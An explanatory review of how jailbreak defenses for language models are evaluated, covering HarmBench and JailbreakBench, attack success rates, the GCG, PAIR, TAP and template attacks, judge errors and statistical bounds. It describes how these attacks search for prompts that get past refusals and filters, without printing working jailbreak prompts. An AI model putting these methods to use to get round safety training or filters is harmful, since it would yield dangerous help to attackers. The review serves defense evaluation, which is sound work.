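# What a Fixed Automated Jailbreaking Attacker Can and Cannot Show About a Defense

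## How jailbreak defenses are tested

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon or breaking into a computer. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give that help anyway. Researchers have proposed many defenses against jailbreaks. They usually test a new defense by running one or more published attack algorithms against the defended model and reporting how often the attacks succeed. A low success rate can result from a strong defense or from weak attacks.

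Much of the best evidence about defenses concerns a related problem, prompt injection, in which the user is the victim. An attacker plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against the user's wishes. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two problems by whose intent the attacker defeats, which is the developer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection. A jailbreak typically produces harmful text, while a prompt injection can send a user's private data to a stranger or delete the user's files.

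Researchers use the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" in different ways. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls planted instructions "indirect prompt injection", because it also recognizes a direct kind, in which the user overrides the instructions of whoever built the application. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, treat jailbreaks as one form of prompt injection. A success rate for one problem doesn't measure the other, so anyone comparing results has to check which one the researchers measured.

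### The main kinds of defense

Nasr and colleagues sort the defenses they studied into four groups:

- **Defensive prompts** add protective text around the input. Prompt Sandwiching, a defense against prompt injection, repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the model does not lose track of it. RPO, a defense against jailbreaks, uses an optimization program to find the protective wording.
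- **Training against attacks** fine-tunes the model on examples of attacks, in the hope that it will also resist attacks it has not met. Circuit Breakers applies the idea to jailbreaks and StruQ to prompt injection.
- **Filters** are separate models that read the input or the output and block whatever they classify as unsafe. PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor are examples.
- **Checks that rely on a secret** use something the attacker presumably does not know. Data Sentinel, a defense against prompt injection, asks a model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the key, the system flags the text, because instructions inside it have probably taken over.

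Some defenses fit none of these groups. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that acts inside the model while it writes. It compares how widely the model spreads its attention during writing with the spread over the user's prompt, and weakens part of the model's internal computation when the difference grows and persists. Luo and Han prefer to sort defenses by where they act, in six stages from training to a guard on the output, because a deployed system can combine several defenses.

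### One test from start to finish

A test starts with a list of harmful requests, called behaviors. The two most widely used lists are from 2024. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) wrote the 510 behaviors in *HarmBench*, 400 of them in text alone and 110 with an image. They drew on the usage policies of four AI companies and dropped requests that many people make for good reasons, such as writing encryption code. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) assembled the 100 harmful requests in *JailbreakBench* and paired each with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, a request for a fake charity's business model is paired with a question about businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. The harmless requests make it possible to detect a defense that scores well by refusing anything that sounds suspicious.

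The attack then turns each request into one or more test cases, which are rewritten or extended versions meant to get past the refusal. The defended model answers every test case. In HarmBench, the model always picks the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), so the same test case gets the same answer each time. The model stops after 512 tokens.

Finally, a judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether each answer counts as a success. HarmBench's main judge is a language model that Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned. It is meant to count an answer as a success if the tested model carried out the request or clearly tried to, so that a model doesn't seem safe just because it is incompetent. For example, a malicious program that does not run still counts.

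The result is an attack success rate, or ASR. For a behavior $y$, an attack $g$ that produces $N$ test cases $x_1, \dots, x_N$, a model $f$, and a judge $c$ that returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, Mazeika and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f(x_i),y).$$

This is a share of attempts. Many papers instead report a share of requests, counting a request as broken if any attempt on it works. The two figures can differ widely. Suppose an attack makes ten attempts on each of 100 requests, and succeeds exactly once on 60 of the requests and never on the other 40. Its ASR is 6% by attempts and 60% by requests. Luo and Han list three definitions in use: the average over attempts, success on any of several attempts, and success by any of several variants of an attack. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) tried a list of attacks in a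 set order on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 without an added defense. The share of requests broken was 36% after one attack, 69% after three and 77% after five.

The choice of judge can matter even more. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that translate requests into languages with little training data. Their mean ASR was 96.0% when judged by keyword matching and 2.7% when judged by a model following a detailed scoring guide. Chao and colleagues had three experts label answers to jailbreak prompts, added harmless examples, and compared six automatic judges with the labels. A rule that matches strings of text agreed with the labels in 56.0% of cases, HarmBench's judge in 78.3%, and the general-purpose model Llama-3-70B in 90.7%. HarmBench's judge erred mostly on harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking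 Evaluators* (2026) compared six judges on two other sets of human labels and found HarmBench's among the stronger ones, so its standing depends partly on what the test set contains.

A defense paper reports such figures in a table. The table below and the defense it describes are invented. Each attack row gives the share of 100 harmful requests on which that attack succeeded at least once.

| Invented example | No defense | Older filter | New defense |
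|---|---|---|---|
| Stored role-play prompts | 62% | 21% | 1% |
| Automated search for a suffix | 48% | 9% | 0% |
| Rewriting by a second model | 71% | 38% | 4% |
| Average of the three attacks | 60% | 23% | 2% |
| Harmless requests refused | 5% | 14% | 7% |

The paper would claim that its defense cuts the average attack success rate (ASR) from 60% to 2%, beats the older filter, and adds few refusals of harmless requests. Real papers look much the same. Dang and colleagues ran seven known jailbreak attacks against their defense and seven rival defenses, and reported that theirs held an average of 97.00% of the time on one model and 98.43% on another.

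How well a defense scores depends on which attacks researchers test it against. Chao and colleagues tested a perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, on the open model Vicuna. The filter cut the success rate of GCG, an attack that appends an optimized and usually garbled string to the request, from 80% to 3%. The success rate of PAIR, in which a second language model writes fluent rewordings of the request, stayed at 69%.

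### Fixed, static, iterative and defense-aware attacks

An attacker is fixed if researchers choose the procedure and its settings without regard to the defense under test and run it unchanged. The simplest fixed attacker uses a static attack, which sends prepared prompts and never alters them in response to the target. Chao and colleagues tested defenses with static attacks. They took the prompts that each attack had found against the undefended model and sent them again with the defense in place. They warn that this attack success rate is only a lower bound on what the strongest attack could achieve.

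An iterative attack uses the target's answers, scores or gradients to improve its next attempt. A defense-aware attack is one that somebody has altered to counter a particular defense, using knowledge of how that defense works. An attack can have either property without the other, though the two are easy to confuse because both involve an attack that changes. An algorithm can respond to its target thousands of times and still be fixed if nobody adjusted it for the defense, while a person who has studied a filter can write a single prompt to get past it without iterating.

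| | Does not use the target's responses | Uses the target's responses |
|---|---|---|
| **Not altered for the defense (fixed)** | Static attack: a stored set of prompts | Published search algorithm, run as it comes |
| **Altered for the defense (defense-aware)** | One prompt written with the defense in mind | Search with its goal or method changed to counter the defense |

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* gives a clear example of a fixed attacker that uses feedback. The study used a library of 30 reproduced jailbreak attacks, which stayed the same throughout and for every defense. In some runs, a scheduler changed the order in which it tried the attacks on later requests, based on successes and failures on earlier ones.

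The literature uses "adaptive" both for attacks tailored to a defense and for attacks that respond to the model's replies. Chao and colleagues use it for attacks tailored to the defense under evaluation, and Nasr and colleagues for attackers who change their strategy to counter a defense's design and devote substantial resources to doing so. In *AJAR*, Dou and Yang (2026) use it for attacks that react to refusals and revise their approach over several turns; their experiments don't tailor attacks to a defense. Dang and colleagues also use it for attacks that refine prompts in response to the model's behavior. NIST uses the word in both senses, once for attacks that take account of a system's protections and once for an attack that escalates over a conversation. In Luo and Han's study, "Adaptive" is the name of a ready-made attack. A statement that a defense withstood adaptive attacks may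 therefore mean only that its designers ran an off-the-shelf algorithm with a feedback loop.

### What the attacker can see and know

Researchers use a threat model to specify an attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to the target model. With full, or "white-box", access, the attacker has the model's parameters, can watch its internal states, and can compute gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would change the output. The other two levels are both "black-box", meaning the attacker can only send inputs and see what the model returns. At one level, the attacker sees the output text and the probabilities the model assigned to possible tokens. At the more restricted level, the attacker sees only the text.

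The attacks researchers can run depend on their access to the model. GCG needs gradients, while PAIR needs only text. Researchers can partly get around this limit through transfer, developing a prompt on an open model and sending it to a closed one. Luo and Han did this in a study restricted to black-box attacks by including prompts that white-box methods had produced on other models.

Access to the model is separate from knowledge of the defense. An attacker who sees only text may still have read the paper that describes the filter. Security engineers have a long-standing rule for this situation, which comes from an 1883 article on military cryptography. In it, August Kerckhoffs required that a cipher system cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". According to *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), the rule means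 that security must rest on the choice of keys alone and that designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public.

Nasr and colleagues apply the principle to language models. They assume an attacker who knows the defense's design and has ample computing power, so that a test measures the strength of the defense rather than the limits of the attacker. Under this rule, the operator of a defense such as Data Sentinel may keep its key secret, since a key is easy to replace, but must assume that attackers know how the check works. NIST, however, calls black-box attacks the most practical, because they need only the interfaces open to ordinary users, and says the main reason to study attackers with full knowledge is to prepare for the worst case. Which attacker to assume therefore depends on the claim being tested. A claim that a defense is robust concerns the worst case,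 which a fixed attacker does not represent because it makes no use of the defense's design, even when that design is public.

### Why researchers adopted standard attackers

Before 2024, attack papers were very hard to compare. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different evaluation setups in earlier work, with few attacks in common. Even the length of the model's answers could change the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30% when a judge matched strings of text. Chao and colleagues also complained that some researchers withheld their prompts or code, and that others tested commercial models that changed without notice.

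Standard attackers cost less than skilled people, whose work on each new model takes time and money and varies with the person. Anyone can repeat a test by rerunning the same code or resending the same prompts. JailbreakBench publishes the prompts along with the model's answers and the judge's verdicts. Standard attackers also allow comparisons that scattered experiments could not. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attacks against 33 models and defenses and found that every model failed against at least one attack, but no attack worked on all of them.

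The two benchmarks differed in how they handled attacks. HarmBench was designed to compare attacks as well as defenses, and ran both through one pipeline. Chao and colleagues standardized the requests, the judge and the way defenses were run, but left the implementation of attacks open because they expected attacks to differ from one defense to the next. Nasr and colleagues found that by late 2025 researchers typically tested defenses with stored prompts from earlier work, generic algorithms on small computing budgets, or both, rather than attacks adapted to each defense.

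In 2026 researchers still use the two benchmarks, but often only parts of them. Luo and Han took JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests, scored the answers with HarmBench's judge, and ran 19 attacks and 15 defenses. Dou and Yang took 200 behaviors from HarmBench and scored the answers on a five-point scale from other work. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* applied JailbreakBench's requests to models from 2025 and 2026, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.2, and also tested GPT-5.2 behind three established defenses. Two papers that name the same benchmark may therefore share a list of requests but differ in the attacks, the judge and the number of attempts.

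## How the standard automated attackers search and where they stop

Most automated attackers run the same loop. Nasr and colleagues divide it into four steps: the attacker proposes candidate prompts, scores them, selects the most promising, and updates whatever produces the next candidates. Four families of attack carry out these steps differently, and each choice limits what the attacker can find.

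| Family | What it searches | What guides it | Access it needs | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search (GCG) | Strings of tokens added to the request | The probability of a chosen opening to the answer | The model's parameters | After a set number of steps |
| Rewriting by an attacker model (PAIR) | Fluent prompts that a second model can write | The target's answers and a judge's verdicts | Text only | At the first success or after 90 queries |
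| Tree search (TAP) | The same, along several branches at once | An evaluator's scores from 1 to 10 | Text only | At the first success or after ten rounds |
| Fixed templates | A finished list of wrappers for the request | Nothing | Text only | At the first success or the end of the list |

### Gradient search: GCG

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). The attack leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends a suffix, 20 tokens long by default. Each position can hold any token in the model's vocabulary. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than $10^{89}$ suffixes, so the attack has to search rather than try them all.

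A search needs some way to tell a better suffix from a worse one. GCG fixes a short opening in which the model agrees to the request, and computes how probable that opening is. If $x$ is the prompt with its suffix and $y^{*}$ is the chosen opening, the quantity to minimize, called the loss, is

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-\log p(y^{*}\mid x).$$

A lower loss means a more probable opening. Zou and colleagues reasoned that once a model has begun to comply, it will probably go on to give the harmful answer.

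At each step, GCG uses gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would lower the loss most, and lists the best 256 for each position. That makes 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible changes of a single token. The gradient gives only an approximation, so GCG draws 512 of these changes at random, computes the exact loss for each, and keeps the best one. The next step starts from there. By default there are 500 steps, so the whole search takes

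$$500 \times 512 = 256{,}000$$

evaluations to optimize 20 tokens, or 12,800 per token.

In each of the 256,000 evaluations, the model only computes the probability of a prepared opening. It doesn't write an answer, so there is nothing for a judge to check. The published algorithm returns its suffix after the last step, whether or not the suffix works, but implementations add their own checks. According to *Mind the Inconspicuous* (2024), the original code examines an answer every 50 steps. The version in that paper waits until the loss falls below a threshold and then stops at the first harmful answer.

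Papers that call their attack GCG also give it very different budgets. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) kept the default settings, which allow about 256,000 evaluations per request. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) allowed the same number when they tested two defenses in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, but their attacks were static, so none of those evaluations were used to search for a way past the defenses. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compared models with different safety training in *Risk Under Pressure* and ran at most 10 steps of 128 candidates, or 1,280 evaluations, which is one two-hundredth of the default.

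### Rewriting by an attacker model: PAIR

Chao and Robey's group introduced PAIR, which searches among human-readable prompts. A second language model, the attacker, writes a prompt. The target answers it, and a judge decides whether the answer is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the attacker receives the prompt, the answer and the verdict, comments on what to improve, and writes another version. The attacker's context includes all its earlier attempts, but the target receives only the current prompt.

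PAIR's attacker starts with instructions to use role-play, logical argument or an appeal to authority. By default, PAIR runs 30 separate conversations of up to three rounds each, for at most 90 queries. The designers preferred many short conversations because most successes came in the first or second round. In conversations of more than 50 rounds, performance fell as the attacker got stuck repeating itself.

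With these settings, PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 requests against the open model Vicuna, averaging ten queries per success. It succeeded on 4% against Llama-2 and none against Claude 2.1. The result also depends on the attacker model. Against Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests with the open model Mixtral as the attacker and 69% with GPT-3.5. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's safety training made it a worse attacker.

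PAIR's judge affects the search as well as the final score. The designers chose Llama Guard, a safety classifier, because it rarely classified harmless answers as jailbreaks. On 100 expert-labeled answers, it made this error 7% of the time but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. When it misses one, PAIR rejects a prompt that worked and has the attacker change it.

### Tree search: TAP

A PAIR conversation follows a single line of revisions, so one bad idea early can waste the whole conversation. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP, which adds branching. In each round, the attacker model writes four variations of every prompt it has kept. An evaluator model first removes those that have drifted from the original request. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. A score of 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search.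 Otherwise TAP keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts and starts another round, up to a limit of ten rounds.

These settings allow 4 queries in the first round, 16 in the second and 40 in each of the remaining eight, or 340 in all. TAP usually needs far fewer. Against GPT-4 Turbo, it succeeded on 84% of 50 requests with an average of 22.5 queries.

Mehrotra and colleagues tested the two additions separately on that model. Without branching, TAP succeeded on 48% of requests, even though they repeated this version up to 40 times per request to give it a comparable number of queries. Without the removal of off-topic prompts, it succeeded on 72% and needed 55.4 queries. Off-topic prompts waste queries, and they can also fill all ten places and push out every on-topic prompt.

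TAP's extra breadth didn't help everywhere. On Llama-2 it succeeded on 4% of requests, compared with 54% for GCG, a figure Mehrotra and colleagues took from an early version of the PAIR paper. In the later version, which used a different list of requests and Llama Guard as judge, GCG succeeded on 2% on the same model.

### Fixed templates

A template attack wraps every request in the same prepared text. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (*Jailbroken*, 2023) gave two reasons why this can work. A template can make a model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. It can also put the request in a form, such as an encoding, that the model understands but its safety training didn't cover. Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the requests tested, against models including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Most of these attacks needed no feedback from the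 target model.

In *Risk Under Pressure*, a template attacker picks at random from eight wrappers, up to ten times per request, and stops at the first success. The target's answers don't affect which wrapper it picks next. The attack takes few resources and is easy to repeat, but its wording is public and doesn't change, so developers can train a model or a filter to recognize it. Chao and colleagues tested the ten most successful templates from a public website and found that they worked on an average of 56% of requests against Vicuna, 3% against GPT-4 and none against two Claude models. They note that a careful filter could catch such distinctive wording.

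### How a search can fail against a weak defense

**GCG optimizes for a compliant opening, which a model can produce without giving a harmful answer.** In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) ran 800 GCG attacks on four models and labeled the answers by hand. About 90% of the attacks failed on each model. When GCG reached a lower loss, outright refusals became rarer, but incomplete and evasive answers replaced them. Most attacks still failed when the researchers wrote the opening into the model's answer themselves, which is the best result GCG could achieve.

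The next experiment still used GCG but had it aim for different openings for the model's reply, chosen because they suited each model and tended to lead to full answers. The attack's success rate on Llama-3 rose from 16% to 70%, and to 80% when GCG wrote the whole prompt instead of a suffix. Llama-3's safety training had protected it mainly against the usual opening, so a test with standard GCG would have made that training look much stronger than it was.

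Other objectives have their own loopholes. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) describes an attack that tried to minimize the probability of a list of common refusal phrases. Llama-2 models satisfied the objective by refusing in mock-Shakespearean English.

**The signal can be blocked or misleading.** A filter that replaces every unsafe answer with the same refusal hides from the attacker whether a prompt nearly worked. When Mehrotra and colleagues used Llama Guard as such a filter for GPT-4 Turbo, PAIR's success fell from 44% of requests to 22%, while TAP's fell only from 84% to 80%. Someone who tested the filter with PAIR alone would conclude that it halves the number of successful attacks, yet it barely reduced the success of TAP, a broader search of the same kind. The experiment doesn't show how much of PAIR's drop came from the lost feedback.

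A prompt that works can also have a worse loss than prompts that fail. *GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM* (2026) applied GCG to a model that doesn't write its answers strictly from left to right. In one set of candidate prompts, the only one that worked had the third-worst loss. In one version of the attack, the share of runs that found a working prompt at some step was 11 percentage points higher than the share that returned one at the end, because some runs discarded the working prompts they had found.

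**An automated attacker may search only one style of input.** The perplexity filter described in the previous section stopped GCG's garbled suffixes but let most of PAIR's fluent prompts through. SmoothLLM, a defense that randomly alters several copies of each prompt before the model answers, also works better against GCG than PAIR, though the difference is smaller. In the PAIR paper, it cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 56% of requests to 5%, and PAIR's from 88% to 39%. Changing a few characters can ruin a suffix that GCG tuned token by token, but a story or an argument often still works.

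Even without an added defense, a model can resist one kind of search better than another. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) found GCG less effective on larger models, probably because the loss is harder to minimize there. Ehghaghi and colleagues saw the same pattern with their short version of GCG, which succeeded on 99% of requests against a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 73% against one with 7 billion. The success rate of the template attack, which uses a stock prompt, fell only from 99% to 94% between the same two models.

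**The settings or the code can be wrong.** GCG edits tokens, but users of a hosted model can send only text, and some token sequences never result from tokenizing text. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a paper on a toolbox for running attacks, found that the usual checks had let such sequences through in 94% of 3,000 GCG runs. Correcting this and related errors raised the attack success rate by up to 28% on some models, even though the attack, requests and model weights stayed the same.

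*Sockpuppetting* (2026) collects published GCG success rates on Llama-2-7B ranging from 23.7% to 88%, and attributes the spread mainly to randomness in the attack. Differences in the experiments probably contribute too. The 88% matches Zou and colleagues' result for a single suffix optimized over 25 requests at once, but they got 56% when they optimized a separate suffix for each request.

Scoring errors can instead make an attack look too strong, as keyword matching did for the translation attacks described earlier. *Baseline Defenses* used a similar rule based on refusal phrases. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) ran GCG for 250 steps on 22 requests against the small model Gemma-2-2B. The attack had 8 successes under a phrase-based rule and 3 under HarmBench's judge.

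**The search can stop too early.** Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG for ten steps on Qwen3-4B, and it succeeded on 36% of requests. PAIR succeeded on 98% and the templates on 86%. On a version of the model with extra safety training, PAIR and the templates succeeded less often, but GCG's rate rose to 67%. Someone relying on the short GCG run alone would have concluded that the extra training made the model easier to jailbreak.

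More optimization steps don't always help. When Zou and colleagues optimized a suffix on open models and tested it on closed ones, its success against the closed models rose during the first half of the run and then began to fall, because the suffix had become too closely fitted to the open models.

### How much one configuration can hide

Each attack is a family of variants that differ in instructions, length and other settings, and papers often report results for only one. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) measured what this leaves out and proposed two figures to report alongside the attack success rate (ASR), which here means the share of requests on which the attack succeeds.

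The first, the Variant Sensitivity Measure, shows how far the best configuration stands above the average:

$$\text{Variant Sensitivity}=\frac{\text{best ASR}-\text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}.$$

It is 0 if all variants do equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. The second, Union Coverage, is the share of requests that at least one variant breaks.

Suppose a researcher tries three variants of an attack on ten requests. The numbers are invented.

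| Variant | Requests broken | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
| B | 5, 6, 7 | 30% |
| C | 1, 8, 9 | 30% |

The best ASR is 60% and the mean is 40%, so Variant Sensitivity is (60 − 40) / 60 = 0.33. Together the variants break every request except the tenth, so Union Coverage is 90%. A paper that reported only variant A would miss three of the nine vulnerable requests.

Maple and colleagues first applied the measures to PAIR. They took 100 requests from HarmBench and combined PAIR's three sets of instructions with limits of one, two and three rounds, which gave nine configurations. They ran one conversation per configuration and scored the answers with HarmBench's judge.

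Their other test used bijection learning, an attack that teaches the target a letter-substitution code and then makes the request in that code. They varied how many letters the code changes and how many examples the target sees, giving 36 configurations in total.

| Attack and target | Best ASR | Mean ASR | Variant Sensitivity | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
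| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

In every row, the best configuration missed at least 18% of the requests, and each of those was broken by some other configuration. The best choice can also change from one study to the next. Maple and colleagues found that PAIR's appeal-to-authority instructions were the most successful on both of their targets. In the original PAIR paper, the appeal to authority was typically the least effective, and role-play found 82 of the 88 jailbreaks on Vicuna. A researcher who chose role-play because of that paper would have measured a 53% success rate on Mistral-7B instead of 69%.

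Both measures depend heavily on which variants the researcher includes. In the invented example, adding a fourth variant that breaks nothing would raise Variant Sensitivity from 0.33 to 0.5 and leave Union Coverage unchanged. In the PAIR results, runs that stopped after one round similarly lower the mean. Counting only the three-round runs on Mistral-7B raises the mean to 59% and reduces Variant Sensitivity from 0.425 to 0.145, so most of the sensitivity came from the number of rounds rather than the choice of instructions.

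The bijection results need even more careful interpretation because, on all three models, the best configuration used a "code" that left all 26 letters unchanged, so the target received a readable request. Most of the configurations that did encode the request succeeded on few or no requests, which lowered the mean.

Union Coverage can also rise just because the attacker gets more attempts. Three sets of instructions give an attacker three tries at each request, and running the best set three times might have broken some of the same additional requests. Maple and colleagues didn't make that comparison. Their figures still show that a defender can't assume the whole attack family will fail on a request because one configuration did.

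Researchers can vary the attack algorithm as well as its settings, and AI agents can now do this too. According to *Claudini* (2026), agents with access to more than 30 earlier methods designed white-box attacks that succeeded on up to 80% of weapons-related requests to one OpenAI safety model, compared with less than 50% for existing methods. "The strongest available attack" therefore means the strongest one found by a certain date. A defense paper that uses the phrase should give that date and list the attacks it compared, because a stronger attack may appear even if the defense and the attacker's computing budget stay the same.

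## What a low attack success rate does and does not show

A claim that a defense is robust covers every attack its threat model allows. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of permitted attackers and $s(a)$ the true success rate of attacker $a$. The defense's vulnerability is the success rate of the best attacker,

$$V=\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} s(a),$$

so $V \ge s(a_0)$ for any single attacker $a_0$ that researchers happen to run. A test with one attacker gives a lower bound on vulnerability and no upper bound. If the attacker really succeeds on 80% of requests, vulnerability is at least 80%, whatever other tests find. If it succeeds on 2%, vulnerability could be anywhere from 2% to 100%.

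Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, pointed out that a defender must show that no attack can work, because an attacker needs only one that does. Nasr and colleagues conclude that experiments can't prove a defense robust. At most, evaluators can try hard to break the defense and fail.

Running several attacks can raise the lower bound if researchers combine the results correctly. Athalye and colleagues recommend taking the best attack for each input and averaging over inputs. In the first section's invented results table, three attacks succeeded on 1%, 0% and 4% of requests against the new defense, and the paper reported the average, 2%. But an attacker can choose the attack that works best, so the bound is at least 4%. It is 5% if the role-play prompts broke a request that the rewriting attack missed.

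### Four explanations for a low rate

| Possible explanation | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The defense is strong | Many different attacks fail, including well-funded ones altered for this defense |
| The search failed | An attack with less access or less computation does better |
| The budget was too small | The success rate was still rising when the run stopped |
| The judge missed successes | People find harmful answers among those scored as failures |

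A low attack success rate may reflect a strong defense, a weak attack, or both. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) attacked Llama-2-Chat-7B with a handwritten template, which succeeded on none of 50 requests. They then added a suffix and improved it by random search, keeping changes that made a compliant opening more probable, and this attack succeeded on about half of the requests. When they started the search from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request, the attack succeeded on all 50. The model, the requests and the judge were the same throughout, so a researcher who tried only the template would have reported a 0% success rate for a model that was vulnerable on every request.

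A failed search often leaves signs. An attacker with more access or freedom should do at least as well as one with less, so doing worse suggests a fault in the attack. Athalye and colleagues listed five such signs for image classifiers, including attacks without gradients beating attacks that use them, and random guessing finding inputs that a gradient search missed. Ehghaghi and colleagues' ten-step GCG run shows the same pattern in a jailbreak test. GCG had full access to the model but did far worse than PAIR, which saw only text.

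The absence of these signs proves little, because some defenses disrupt gradients without producing the signs. For this reason, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticized researchers who had begun to treat the five signs as a complete test.

A success rate that has stopped rising is weak evidence that the attacker's budget was large enough. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) found that a standard attack on image classifiers stopped making progress after a few iterations, although a better-designed search went further. More steps don't help a search that is stuck, so researchers need to try a different starting point, objective or kind of attack before they can attribute the plateau to the defense.

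### Sampling error and the choice of attacker

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as success, which requests an attacker might make, and the conditions of the attack, including its method and resources. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of that probability, but doesn't help if a different probability is the one that matters. Similarly, the paper argues, adding patients to a medical trial would not make it fair to compare two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

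The difference matters most when an attack never succeeds. Suppose researchers make 1,000 independent attempts and all of them fail. If the true success rate is $p$, the probability of that result is $(1-p)^{1000}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{1000}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.003=0.3\%.$$

For $n$ attempts without a success, the bound is roughly $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three.

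The bound applies only to further attempts that use the same attack, settings, defended model and judge, on requests drawn in the same way from the same source. If we treat Andriushchenko and colleagues' 50 requests as a random sample, the template's zero successes give an upper bound of about 6% on its success rate for similar requests. Their strongest attack succeeded on 100% of the same requests, which doesn't contradict the bound because the bound covers only the template.

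The attempts must also be independent. Ten attempts on each of 100 requests make 1,000 attempts, but attempts on the same request tend to succeed or fail together. For a claim about the share of requests that this attack can break, the safer sample size is 100, which raises the bound from 0.3% to about 3%. The same limits apply when a run of failures is used to estimate the minimum dollar cost of an attack.

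### Different answers to the same prompt

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal once may get a full answer the next time. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) measured how often this happens. Each of 20 open models answered 10,329 jailbreak prompts ten times, and a judge scored every answer from 0 to 1. Most prompts got the same score all ten times. But for nearly one in five, the scores ranged from 0 to 1, and for about a quarter, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.75 apart. Some of this variation may come from the judge, which was also a language model.

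If a prompt works one time in five, a test that samples one answer will miss it 80% of the time, while a test that samples ten independent answers will miss it 11% of the time. HarmBench avoids this variation by always picking the most likely token, but it therefore doesn't measure what happens when a user sends the same prompt again.

Even an accurate average over single attempts doesn't show how success rates vary across prompts, which affects the risk from repeated attempts. An average of 10% could mean that 10 of 100 prompts always work, or that every prompt works one time in ten. After ten attempts per prompt, the share that has worked at least once would still be 10% in the first case but about 65% in the second. Chouldechova and colleagues found a related effect when they varied a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. The average success rate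 on a single attempt hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the distribution of success rates across prompts changed greatly.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't always remove the randomness. Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times with the temperature at zero and a fixed random seed, and the token probabilities it returned still varied.

### Errors by the judge

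A judge can miss real jailbreaks, which makes a defense look stronger, or count harmless answers as jailbreaks, which makes it look weaker. Let $t$ be the true success rate, $m$ the share of real jailbreaks the judge misses, and $f$ the share of harmless answers it counts as jailbreaks. On average, the test will report

$$(1-m)\,t+f\,(1-t).$$

With Llama Guard's error rates from the PAIR paper ($m=47\%$ and $f=7\%$), a true success rate of 50% would appear as 30%, and a true rate of 2% as about 8%. This qualifies the lower-bound argument, because even a high attack success rate shows weakness only to the extent that the counted successes are real.

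These errors are hard to correct for because they change from one test to another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic judges with human labels on answers from four open models under five attacks. The judges' accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the subject of the request, and on average was only slightly better than chance. However, the human labelers saw only answers that another judge had already scored as harmful. This left out most plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so the judges would probably do much better on a full set of answers. The study also can't show how many jailbreaks that first judge missed.

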